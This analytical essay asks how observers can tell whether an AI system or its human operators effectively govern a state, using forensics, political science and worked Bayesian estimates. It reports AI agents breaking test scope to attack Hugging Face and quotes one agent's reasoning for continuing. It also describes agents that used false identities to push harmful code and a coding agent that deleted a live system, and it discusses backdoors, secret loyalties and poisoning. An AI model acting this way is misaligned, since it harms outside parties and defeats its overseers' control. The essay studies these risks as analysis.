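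The records included the agents' written reasoning, which an investigator could use to examine who directed the attack. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No human directed the attack, although people at OpenAI had set the tasks, built the environment and reduced the safeguards. Hugging Face could not have established most of this from its own logs.

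OpenAI had these records all along, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could have found out about the attack sooner by using them.

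If the directorate's staff are sincerely astonished by the 412 names, that adds to other testimony that nobody gave an order, but they may still be able to cancel the list quickly.

The independent check on OpenAI's account also covered only part of the events. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes the whole attack on Hugging Face, so the limit does not undermine their account of it, but it leaves out the origins in May and an earlier break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 4 to 6 July. A directorate could mislead foreign inspectors by showing them genuine logs from a single week that leave out important earlier events.

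### An espionage campaign that people directed

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign in which intruders used Claude to break into organisations. It judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible (Kraprayoon and Ee, *When AI runs the operations*). Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a handful of important decisions.

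*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, explains that Claude could not have run such an operation alone at the time. The intruders built software that helped it carry out multi-stage attacks and gave it hacking tools, most of them commercial or freely available. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or made up data.

| | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 |
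|---|---|---|
| Who did most of the work? | AI agents | An AI model |
| Who chose the target? | The agents | People |
| What was the aim? | Answers to a test | Intelligence |
| Who identified the source? | OpenAI, which had deployed the agents | Anthropic, which had supplied the model |

A victim would have found the two operations hard to tell apart by their methods, because both involved large numbers of automated steps. Invented data would show that a language model was involved, but models invent data whether or not a person chose the target.

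The campaign also shows why the share of work a machine does is a poor measure of who is in charge. People did perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the work, but that included deciding whom to spy on. Similarly, the head of the directorate could leave every arrest, road closure and account freeze to the system and still rule, as long as he decided once a month who counts as an enemy.

The style of an operation may also become less useful for identifying who directed it. Investigators often identify state-backed hackers, which they call advanced persistent threats or APTs, by their habitual techniques. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that these techniques could converge as different groups adopt AI agents, making attribution much harder. If the police and the border service in our president's country use the same model, investigators will not be able to tell from an operation's style which of them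 planned it.

The supplier of a model may therefore be the best source of evidence. Anthropic could see what the intruders had asked Claude to do, but the victims could not. If the directorate rents its model from a foreign company, that company may have records of the instructions behind the village list, unless its contract lets customers switch off logging. A cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues thought the most reliable sign currently available that an agent is operating was traffic to the few providers that run the most capable models. Such traffic would show that an agent was working but not for whom. If the regime runs everything in its own data centre, outsiders will see almost none of this traffic.

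### Knowing who acted without knowing why

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) studies 18 incidents from this year and assesses the evidence about who acted separately from the evidence about why. Its account of who acted in the Hugging Face attack is fairly precise. Roughly 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, about 700 of them took part in the attack, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days.

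The agents' motives are less clear. OpenAI first said that its models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". In late August it described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions could be right, because an agent can try to solve an evaluation in a way that defeats its purpose. Neither fully explains why agents with different tasks helped one another. According to OpenAI's researchers, some reasoned that helping the group would save everyone time. The evidence is consistent with some mixture of pursuing a score, repeating habits from training, and following what other agents did.

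Lemieux and Abouzeid take a criminological approach, using the sociologist Robert Merton's idea that people under pressure to reach a goal often find their own route when the permitted one is blocked. The incidents fit that pattern, but the two authors separate theories that merely fit the pattern of events from those that explain the events at least as well as their rivals, and from those that the evidence distinguishes from their rivals. They claim causal support only in the third case. They also treat an agent's written reasoning as a record of what it wrote and draw no conclusion about mental states. Their sample contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it cannot show how common this behaviour is.

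Evidence from several developers' models can at least make a hidden human purpose less likely. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents built on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, deliberately giving them internet access. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, agents created false identities to persuade a real person to accept harmful code. It is hard to see whose secret plan that would serve. If the directorate's copy of a model behaved strangely and other countries' copies did not, suspicion would fall more heavily on somebody at the directorate.

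The definition of capture by AI requires that the system follow nobody's instructions. Although the definition does not mention motive, checking this requirement sometimes means examining the system's motive, because somebody may have trained it to serve them.

### How conclusions weaken as access narrows

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use an invented case to show how much an investigation depends on the investigator's access to the system. Three investigators examine an AI assistant at a financial firm that began steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually made an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have corrupted its training data or the documents it consults, or an update may have changed its behaviour.

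The company that made the model has white-box access, which covers the model's internal settings and training data. It can test whether particular training examples caused the behaviour and compare the model with earlier versions. The financial firm has grey-box access, which covers logs, instructions and a record of the tools the assistant used, but not the inside of the model. It can reconstruct what happened before the transaction and say what probably caused it. A regulator with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. It can question the assistant or build a stand-in for it, but can report only low-confidence findings about behaviour.

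In our president's country, the directorate would be in the model maker's position, and a police ministry that uses the system would be in the firm's. The ambassador would be worse off than the regulator because she usually sees some of the outputs and none of the inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not measured how quickly accuracy falls from one kind of access to the next. They list the uncertainty of findings from stand-in models among the unsolved problems.

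Evidence may also be lost almost at once, including the text a system was working from when it made a decision. If the system is updated without notice, an investigator testing it in July may not be testing the version that wrote an arrest list in May. The ambassador can at least keep dated copies of every arrest list and decree, which she may later need to show that the system's behaviour changed on a particular night.

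A defector could strengthen her position by bringing out a copy of a disk. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what such a disk might hold. They installed OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on its user's computer, gave it tasks and compared the disk before and after each one. The richest evidence was in transcripts that recorded the conversation, the model's reasoning and the tools it used.

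OpenClaw also keeps a list of jobs that it will carry out later without a further prompt, which can make a scheduled action look autonomous. If the defector's disk shows no order on the night of the village list, the colonel may have scheduled the job three weeks earlier. An investigator should check the schedule, the standing instructions and any record of approvals before she concludes that nobody asked for the arrests.

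Rerunning the events would not settle the matter either. The model's output partly determines which tools the system uses, so the same inputs can leave different traces. A second run that produced a list of 30 names would not prove that anyone had tampered with the first. Gruber and Hilgert think the central forensic question is how an agent's actions differ from what its user requested, knew or intended, and that current methods struggle to answer it. Their study covered a personal assistant on one machine. The directorate's system would be far larger, and its operators could alter the files.

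### Unprompted acts that serve a person

A system may serve someone even if a complete log contains no order, schedule or standing instruction. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish ordinary backdoors from sophisticated secret loyalties. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, while a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger and looks for ways to help its patron in any situation. One reason for a patron to prefer this kind of loyalty is that it requires no orders that anyone could intercept.

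Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a patron in this way, but expected that this might change soon. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent and coordinated enough to suggest that it is changing, though nobody has reported evidence that they had a hidden patron.

An analyst who ignores secret loyalties will treat a system's autonomy as stronger evidence of capture by AI than it is. Suppose she gives a 45 percent probability to operators who rule by instructing the system, 45 percent to capture by AI and 10 percent to a secret loyalty, which is a form of capture by operators. She then obtains a genuine log in which nobody gives an instruction before the village list. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of such a log if operators rule by instruction, and a 90 percent chance in either other case.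 Her probabilities become 21 percent for rule by instruction, 64 percent for capture by AI and 14 percent for a secret loyalty, so the total for operators is about 36 percent. If she had ignored secret loyalties and started from even odds between the other two, she would have put that total at 25 percent.

The log cannot separate a loyal system from one that serves nobody, because both act unprompted. To separate them she has to look at whom the behaviour favours, and in which circumstances. Bollinger and colleagues use a notation that helps here. They write the probability of a behaviour *v* as depending on circumstances *π*, which an observer can see, and a hidden disposition *θ*, which she cannot. Let *L* be loyalty to the colonel and *N* be loyalty to nobody. If the decisions are independent once the disposition is fixed, the likelihood ratio for a series of them is

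$$\frac{P(v_1 \mid \pi_1, L)}{P(v_1 \mid \pi_1, N)} \times \frac{P(v_2 \mid \pi_2, L)}{P(v_2 \mid \pi_2, N)} \times \cdots \times \frac{P(v_n \mid \pi_n, L)}{P(v_n \mid \pi_n, N)}$$

Suppose that in 20 decisions the colonel's interests coincide with whatever keeps the system in place. The system would behave the same way under each disposition, so each decision has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the analyst learns nothing from them. In three other decisions the interests conflict, as when the system must choose whether to recommend taking money from its own second data centre and giving it to the colonel's regiment. If a loyal system would favour him in such cases 80 percent of the time and a system loyal to nobody 40 percent, each decision in his favour has a likelihood ratio of 2, and three such decisions have a combined ratio of 8.

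Such conflicts are rare, but replacing the model can force one. A careful patron could also limit how often his system favours him. Banerjee and Aarne imagine spies corrupting an AI that writes software. It plants so few flaws that the total stays within the normal range, and the company takes nine months to notice. A colonel who wanted only one thing from his system, such as protection from arrest, might leave no pattern until somebody tried to arrest him.

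With white-box access, investigators could search the training data for planted examples and the model's internals for signs of a hidden purpose, though this might help less than they hope. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the available defences significantly underdeveloped. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of very different sizes. A sophisticated hidden loyalty might take more, but investigators may still be looking for a very small number of documents among millions.

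Favouritism can also be staged. If the head of the directorate wanted to get rid of the colonel, he could train the system to favour the colonel conspicuously and then let a foreign embassy discover the pattern. The colonel's own behaviour is some evidence, because a man who had secretly made the system loyal to himself would probably take risks that make sense only if he expected its protection. If the colonel is as frightened of the arrest lists as everyone else, he may not be behind the favouritism.

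## What happens when staff leave, models are replaced or systems fail

In the 1950s, American social scientists argued over how to tell who ran a city when the mayor might be a front for someone else. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had asked well-informed people in Atlanta who held power, and concluded that a small group, mostly businessmen, ran the city. Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, objected that such a theory is easy to state in a form nobody can disprove. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can say that a hidden group stands behind them, and if that group doesn't rule either, that another stands behind it.

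Theories about who holds power in our president's country can follow the same pattern. An analyst who finds that the head of the directorate doesn't make the decisions may say that the AI does. If the AI turns out to follow instructions, she may suspect a colonel who trained it, and then someone blackmailing the colonel.

Dahl's remedy was a test in which the analyst defines the supposed ruling group in advance, collects a fair sample of important decisions on which its preferences differ from those of other groups, and sees whose preferences regularly prevail. For example, the three men at the directorate might want a new road to run to the port, while the president wants it to run to his home town. If the road goes to the port, that is some evidence that the three men rule, and a dozen such decisions would make a case.

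The test is harder to apply to an AI system. If an analyst infers what the system favours from what the state does, the system will always seem to get its way. She needs a record from before the decision, such as a leaked recommendation for a third route, or evidence of how the same model behaves in another country.

*Power Structure Research*, by the sociologist G. William Domhoff on Who Rules America?, defends Hunter's method. It points out that later studies of Atlanta used both reputations and decisions and found that Hunter had been right about the city. Domhoff isn't neutral in this dispute, since he has long argued that a small elite governs the United States. Still, reputation is probably decent evidence where all the candidates are people. It should work less well for a machine, because officials learn who is powerful by asking for favours and seeing who can grant them, and few would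 think of naming the software.

### Matters that never reach a decision

Dahl's test covers only questions that somebody decides. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argue that power also works through "nondecision-making", which means keeping questions off the agenda so that only "safe" issues come up. An observer who looks only at decisions might count fifty that went the way the generals wanted and miss that nobody had proposed a second supplier for the AI system in four years.

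She can look for such gaps by comparing the system with its neighbours. If the finance ministry reviews the budgets of the army, the railways and the hospitals every year but has never reviewed the directorate's, something is keeping the subject off the agenda. Working out what is much harder. *Nondecisions and Power (1975)* objects that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate covert control from a more general bias built into how institutions work. A general or the software that sorts the cabinet's papers might be dropping proposals for a review, or ministers might have learned that questioning the directorate won't get them promoted.

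Bachrach and Baratz also explain how a perfect record can mislead. If an American president sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, all his bills become law, but he has no power over Congress. They call this the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. The head of the directorate may likewise have learned which orders the system carries out and stopped giving the others. His log would show hundreds of orders and no refusals, and he might not have noticed how much his requests had changed.

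They also hold that a power relation requires a conflict of interests. In one of their examples, a sentry threatens to shoot a man in uniform unless he halts, and the man halts. But he is a trained soldier who would have obeyed any sentry, armed or not, so the threat made no difference. When operators and an AI system favour the same policy, it is as hard to tell which of them holds power as it is with Iran's leader and the Guards. An observer could wait for them to disagree, but they might never do so publicly. A sudden event that removes either the operators or the system can help.

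### What the deaths of leaders revealed

Staff changes are common, but most have causes that make it hard to compare the state's behavior before and after. In *Leaders*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Olken (2012) gives the example of presidents who lose elections because the economy is doing badly. If the economy then recovers, the new president may have had nothing to do with it. Similarly, if a regime dismisses its engineers after a scandal, the scandal alone might change how the state behaves.

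Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. They collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations because assassins may time their attacks for political reasons. Of the 77 leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, they had usable growth data for 57. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

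Growth did not rise or fall on average when a leader died. But if leaders matter, a bad leader's death should help and a good one's should hurt, so Jones and Olken looked at how widely the changes varied. In slightly simplified notation, the variance of the change in growth is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{T} + 2\theta^2 s^2(1-\rho)$$

Here *σ*² is the year-to-year noise in growth, *T* is the number of years on each side of the death, *θ* is how strongly a leader's quality affects growth, *s*² is how much leaders differ in quality, and *ρ* is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. Chance alone would produce the first part, and the second part is zero if leaders make no difference.

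The actual variance was 31 percent greater than chance would produce. Jones and Olken calculate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. The figure was 2.1 points for autocrats, and they detected no effect for leaders of democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and absent in countries with them. As a check, they pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared, as it should have.

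The finding about autocrats has proved less reliable than the method. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, note that the sample included only 22 democratic leaders, which may be too few to reveal an effect. They also report that a later re-run with a newer edition of the same growth data reversed the result, showing an effect for democratic leaders and none for autocrats. Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2009), in *Is Newer Better?*, had already found that growth studies based on annual data are less robust to such revisions. An observer of our president's country should therefore count something herself, such as lorries at a crossing, especially if the system compiles the official statistics.

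If the president died and the arrests, contracts and border closures went on exactly as before, that would strengthen the case that he had already stopped making the decisions. It would not prove this, because his successor might want the same things.

### Four tests

An observer can apply this reasoning to four kinds of event. The predictions are untested in any state that depends on AI.

| Event | If operators have captured the state | If the AI has captured the state | If capture is mixed |
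|---|---|---|---|
| Operators die or lose their posts | Policy moves towards what the new people want | Policy stays the same | Policy stays much the same if the new people take the same advice |
| A new model takes over | Policy stays the same, because the operators give it the same orders | Policy changes, if the new model behaves differently | The operators' aims gradually change with the advice |
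| The system goes down | The operators enforce their wishes by telephone | Nobody enforces the system's decisions | The operators hesitate or choose differently |
| Outsiders offer amnesty or exile | Those who accept can deliver what they promise | Those who accept cannot deliver | The operators consult the system before they answer |

Suppose a helicopter crash in October kills the head of the directorate and one of his two generals. Nobody chose the date of the crash, unlike that of the April dismissals. The most useful policies to watch are those the dead men wanted and the surviving general did not. If the head of the directorate had exempted his home town from the fuel tax, and the exemption ends within a month, he was probably the reason for it. If it continues for a year although all the remaining leaders dislike it, the AI system may be maintaining it.

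People will say that someone arranged the crash, and they may be right. Jones and Olken faced the same suspicion, so they repeated their analysis without air crashes and then without heart attacks, the causes of death that attract the most conspiracy theories, and their results broadly held. An observer with only one crash to study can't make this check, so she should give the crash less weight if there are signs that someone arranged it, such as the surviving general having recently stopped flying.

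The replacement of a model is harder to interpret. If the operators install a new model and the state's behaviour changes as they intended, their success rules out capture by the old one, though the old model may still have been the source of the policy, as it would be under mixed capture or drift. A replacement forced from outside, such as when a foreign supplier withdraws the model or a fire destroys every copy, is a better test of capture by AI. If the operators had been unable to replace the model themselves, that would also be evidence of capture by AI, as with other failed attempts at an override.

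Outages are often accidents that have nothing to do with politics, such as the faulty CrowdStrike security update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide on 19 July 2024. If a similar accident stopped the directorate's system for three days, the prison holding the governor would get no instructions from it. A warden who has the president's signed decree might obey it and release the governor. If the three men rule, one of them should phone the prison within hours to forbid the release. If the AI has captured the state, nobody should call, and the governor may go home.

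The warden might also do nothing, because he expects the system to come back and check what he did. An observer would learn almost nothing from an outage of an hour or two, since most officials would wait it out. A longer one could reveal some of the nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz describe. If three ministers propose a second supplier on the second day of the outage, after four years of not mentioning the idea, the system had probably been suppressing it or making them afraid to raise it.

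Outsiders can create the remaining test themselves by offering something that only people could want. Amnesty and safe exile are better offers than computer chips, which operators and an AI system could both use. Rulers have accepted such offers before. Raoul Cédras, the general who ran Haiti, could bargain with his power because he actually held it. In September 1994, with an American invasion force on its way, he agreed to give it up in return for an amnesty, and he left for Panama the next month.

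Operators' eagerness to accept the offer is weak evidence that they are in control, because frightened engineers with no control over the system might want exile more than a ruling clique would. The offer should therefore depend on something that only a person in control could deliver. For example, an ambassador might promise safe passage to whoever halts the mass arrests in the mountain villages for two months. If the arrests stop, somebody had the power to stop them. If the operators accept eagerly and ask twice for more time, but the arrests are still going on when they arrive at the embassy, they probably couldn't stop them.

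She learns much less from a refusal. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, went into exile in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria agreed to hand him over less than three years later, and he ended up in a British prison for war crimes. Any clique that remembers this might turn down a sincere offer. Under mixed capture, the general might ask the system about the offer, be told it was a trap, and refuse, believing the decision was his own.

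### A region with too many contracts

Suppose one region wins 40 percent of the state's road contracts, although an analyst would expect 20 percent based on its population and number of building firms. In May new operators take over the directorate, and in November a new model replaces the old one.

| Period | Operators | Model | Region's share of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months to May | Old | Old | 40% |
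| May to November | New | Old | 39% |
| Six months from November | New | New | 21% |

The region's share of contracts was 20 points higher than expected. It fell by one point when the operators changed and by 18 when the model changed, which suggests that the extra contracts came from the model.

The analyst should check that the fall isn't chance. If the state awarded 200 contracts in each period, and each award was independent, the standard error of the difference between the last two shares is

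$$\sqrt{\frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{200} + \frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{200}} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 points. A fall of 18 points is four times that, so chance is a poor explanation. With only 20 contracts in each period, the region might have gone from eight to four, which could easily happen by chance.

The new operators might still have caused the fall in November, but with a delay. They would have needed time to learn the job and get their credentials, and many of the contracts signed in the summer would have been under negotiation before they arrived. Jones and Olken dealt with a related problem by delaying the start of the later period by one and then two years, to see whether the effect lasted beyond the transition. The analyst could look at contracts that the directorate both advertised and awarded between August and October. If the region won about 40 percent of those as well, the new operators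 look less likely to be the cause.

Even if the model was the cause, somebody may have wanted it to favour the region. Before they left in May, the old operators could have trained a secret loyalty into the model to keep it sending work to their friends. The shares would be 40, 39 and 21 percent whether they had done this or the model had picked up the habit by itself, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1.

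### Who benefits, and who was only lucky

She can learn more by checking who got the money. Suppose most of the extra contracts went to four firms, three of them owned by cousins of a departed colonel. That would be much more likely if the colonel had arranged it. If the extra work instead went to thirty unrelated firms, and nearly all of it was on the road to the dam that powers the system's data centre, a human beneficiary is harder to find. The system may have favoured that road to keep itself running, although an engineer worried about power cuts would have made the same choice.

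Asking who benefits does not show who has power when somebody gains by luck. Rational choice theory explains politics through the strategies of self-interested actors. *Power and Luck* (Lukes, 2012) examines the theory's claim that telling power from luck has significant implications for judging who holds power. A group can get everything it wants without having done anything to bring it about. For example, the colonel's cousins may own the only firms in the region with tunnelling machines. Or the model may have learned from old records that firms there finish on time, and the cousins profited along with everyone else.

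A change of ownership may separate these cases. If a cousin sells his firm to a stranger and starts another, a model loyal to the colonel's family should begin to favor the new firm, while a model that had learned to trust the old firm's record should keep favoring the old one. This test works only if the model has information about the sale and the sale is real. In a country like our president's, the buyer may be the cousin's driver, holding the firm on his behalf.

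The real beneficiary can also be hidden, so an analyst who fails to find one hasn't shown that none exists. The four firms might pay a general abroad through a company in someone else's name, or the favours might reward a service that outsiders don't know about.

### When the comparison misleads

The contracts example is unusually easy to analyze because the operators changed six months before the model did. New managers often bring new software. If both had arrived in May and the region's share had dropped from 40 to 21 percent, the analyst would know only that at least one of the changes mattered. She might still be able to separate their effects if some offices got the new model later than others. Suppose the new operators took charge of the whole country in May, but half the procurement offices kept the old model until November. If the region's share fell in May only in the offices with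 the new model, the model is the better explanation.

A new model may also behave like the old one because of how it was trained. Its developers might train it on the past three years of contract awards, most of which the old model had made. It would then learn to keep this region's share at 40 percent, and the analyst would wrongly clear the old model. Removing every mention of the region from the training data might not be enough. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues had a language model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists developed a stronger preference for owls too. The effect disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, so a replacement from an unrelated supplier is a better test, as long as it wasn't trained on the old awards either.

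People pass on their preferences as well. If the surviving general fills the dead men's posts with officers from the same academy and the same villages, policy may stay the same because the clique still rules. In Jones and Olken's formula, this is the case in which *ρ* is close to 1 and the second part disappears. They warn that their tests would then find nothing even if leaders mattered a great deal. So an unchanged policy is evidence against the operators holding power only if the new ones wanted something different, which is Dahl's requirement that preferences differ. The analyst should find out what the newcomers wanted before they were appointed, because afterwards they have reason to approve of whatever the system does.

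Advance warning also makes the comparison unreliable. Operators who know they will lose their jobs in May can sign a year's worth of contracts in April, and a system with access to the directorate's calendar could do the same before a new model arrives.

The hardest problem is the small number of events. Two hundred contracts measure the region's share quite precisely, but the model changed only once, and anything else that happened that November, such as the government finishing its mountain roads, could explain the fall. One of Jones and Olken's tests partly addresses this by ranking the change in growth after each leader's death against changes in the same country at other times. If the analyst has 24 other changes in the region's share from earlier years, and the fall in November is larger than all of them, the chance of that happening at random is one in 25. This makes chance a less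 likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out some other event in November as the cause.

Jones and Olken studied 57 deaths, and newer data still overturned part of their result. An observer of one country might see two or three changes of operators in a decade. She could find more changes in the provinces, where local managers retire, fall ill and die without anyone in the capital planning it. Thirty provincial offices might have a dozen such changes in a few years, enough to show whether local managers affect who wins contracts. But if all thirty offices run the same model and switch to its replacement on the same night, that counts as only one change of model.

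## Combining the evidence in a worked assessment

The ambassador has only one change of model to study, so she may never get a decisive test of who governs our president's country. Instead, she will have a handful of reports that each fit several explanations, and one of her analysts has to work out how likely they make each explanation. The rule for updating the odds between two explanations also works for four. But the answer depends heavily on the starting odds and on whether the reports are as independent as they seem.

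### Setting the priors

The analyst should write down her priors before she reads the reports, because afterwards she could easily adjust them to suit the answer. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* offers a count of how autocrats lose power. It covers 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Of the 303 whose fate Svolik could establish, regime insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

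These figures are a good reason to suspect people close to the ruler, but the analyst can't use them as her priors. The 68 percent is the share of falls that insiders caused, and she needs to know how likely it is that this ruler has fallen at all. Svolik also counted rulers who left office, but a figurehead stays in office. The absence of AI systems from the list means very little, because no AI system could run a police force between 1946 and 2008.

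Svolik also separates contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten to remove them, from established ones, who have gathered too much power for that. When established autocrats lose power, their inner circle is usually not the cause. Foreign invaders brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. A president in his nineteenth year may well be established, which would lower the prior for capture by operators. But he may have become contested again by handing so much to the directorate.

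Suppose that before the president tried to free the governor, the analyst put the odds that he still ruled at six to one. She judges that his decree was four times as likely to fail if he had lost power as if he hadn't. Her odds are now six to four, so she starts with a 60 percent probability that he still rules. She has already used the governor's case to reach this figure, so she must not count it again later. She divides the remaining 40 percent into 30 for capture by operators, 7 for mixed capture and 3 for capture by AI. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

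The growing autonomy of AI systems is a reason to raise the 3 percent, though perhaps not by much. Bollinger and colleagues describe two ways people might lose control of an AI. An agent might escape from the computers its developers run it on and gather resources for itself, which in June 2026 they thought would take abilities that existing systems had not fully shown. Or an agent that an institution had properly deployed might go beyond what its operators intended, which requires no new ability. In their example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, received a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage.

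The analyst can see what such incidents change by breaking her 3 percent into parts. Say there is a 20 percent chance that the system follows a course nobody instructed, a 30 percent chance that this course then settles what the state does, and a 50 percent chance that nobody can then reverse it:

$$0.20 \times 0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.03$$

The AWS outage and the attack on Hugging Face are mainly reasons to raise the 20 percent. If she doubles it because of them, the prior rises to 6 percent. She has less reason to raise the 50 percent, because AWS restored service and Hugging Face contained the attack.

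Mixed capture has a higher prior probability than capture by AI because the AI has to do less. It can shape what the operators want without having to defeat an attempt to switch it off.

### Three reports from one country

By December the analyst has three reports. The audit office lost all its staff in April and is still empty. In September the system closed a busy border crossing, which surprised the operators, and they could not reopen it for six days. The operators' relatives have been buying land and companies that they could not have afforded two years ago.

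For each report, she estimates how probable it would be under each explanation. She decides which explanation each row favors based on what purges, failed overrides and private gains tend to indicate, but she is guessing how strongly the row favors it.

| | President decides | Capture by operators | Mixed capture | Capture by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Audit office purged and not refilled | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
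| Operators surprised and unable to reverse a decision | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Operators' relatives enriched | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If *H*ᵢ is one of the four explanations and *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃ are the reports, the probability of that explanation after all three is

$$P(H_i \mid E_1,E_2,E_3)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E_1 \mid H_i)\,P(E_2 \mid H_i)\,P(E_3 \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E_1 \mid H_j)\,P(E_2 \mid H_j)\,P(E_3 \mid H_j)}$$

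She multiplies the numbers in each column, then divides each product by the sum of all four so that the results add up to one. The calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers. We can start with 100,000 imaginary countries in which an embassy has grounds for the same suspicion, and keep only those where each report would turn up.

| Countries remaining | President decides | Capture by operators | Mixed capture | Capture by AI |
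|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60,000 | 30,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| With an empty audit office | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| And a border the operators couldn't reopen | 300 | 150 | 420 | 600 |
| And newly rich relatives | 60 | 90 | 168 | 60 |
| Share of the last row | 16% | 24% | 44% | 16% |

Mixed capture is the most probable explanation overall, although it is not the best explanation for any single report. None of the three reports would be very surprising under mixed capture, while every other explanation fits at least one of them badly. An analyst who had stopped after considering the border closure would have put capture by AI first, at 41 percent.

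Mixed capture is the leading explanation, but at 44 percent it is still more likely to be wrong than right. We can be more confident that the president has lost power, since that is true in 84 percent of the remaining countries.

### When two reports have one source

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the reports are independent under each explanation, and these may not be. With the audit office empty, nobody there catches faults, so even operators who rule the country will get more unpleasant surprises from their software. If that doubles the probability of the border failure from 5 to 10 percent under both the president's rule and the operators', the probability of capture by operators rises to 34 percent, slightly above mixed capture at 32 percent.

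A shared source weakens the case more. The gazette printed the dismissals in April, but suppose that a defected engineer is the analyst's only source both for the claim that the posts are still vacant and for the border story. He would have reason to report both if he wanted an embassy to believe that the system was out of human control, and if he is wrong about who controls it, he may have misread both.

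The crudest remedy is to drop one of his reports. Without the border closure, the probabilities are 33 percent for the president, 49 for the operators, 15 for mixed capture and 3 for the AI. Capture by operators is now the most likely, and the probability of capture by AI has returned to its starting value.

Dropping the report entirely is probably too harsh, since the defector may be telling the truth. The analyst could instead estimate the chance that he would have told the border story whatever had happened. Suppose it is 10 percent. The probability of hearing the story if the operators rule is then

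$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.145$$

which is almost three times the original figure, while under capture by AI it rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. Capture by operators leads again, with 37 percent to mixed capture's 29. The border story was powerful evidence because it seemed so improbable if people were in charge, and this makes it fragile, because a small chance of a false report can easily exceed a small chance of a true one.

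A second source would therefore help the analyst more than a fourth kind of evidence. A lorry driver who queued at the crossing can confirm that it was shut, but not that the operators were trying to open it, and the case against them depends on that attempt.

### When somebody stages the evidence

Whoever holds power may also arrange evidence to mislead observers. Take a sign that an analyst expects to see 60 percent of the time if the AI has captured the state and 10 percent of the time if operators have. The likelihood ratio is 6. Now suppose that a ruling clique would fake this sign 30 percent of the time, because it would rather have foreigners blame a machine. The chance of seeing the sign under capture by operators is

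$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.37$$

and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.60 divided by 0.37, or about 1.6. The analyst has not seen any evidence of fakery. The mere fact that the clique has a motive and the means to fake the sign removes most of its value.

The border failure is a sign of this type. If a ruling clique would stage such a failure 30 percent of the time, the probability of capture by operators rises from 24 to 68 percent. Even a 5 percent chance of staging would make capture by operators slightly more likely than mixed capture.

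Staging could also work in the other direction. A system that controls bank accounts and procurement might keep the operators' relatives rich so that embassies go on dealing with the operators. No system is known to have done this. But suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a system in control would do it. The chance of rich relatives under capture by AI then rises from 10 to 37 percent, and capture by AI becomes the most likely explanation.

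| Change to the calculation | President decides | Capture by operators | Mixed capture | Capture by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 24% | 44% | 16% |
| Prior for AI doubled to 6%, at the president's expense | 13% | 21% | 39% | 28% |
| Border report dropped | 33% | 49% | 15% | 3% |
| 10% chance that the defector would tell the border story regardless | 25% | 37% | 29% | 9% |
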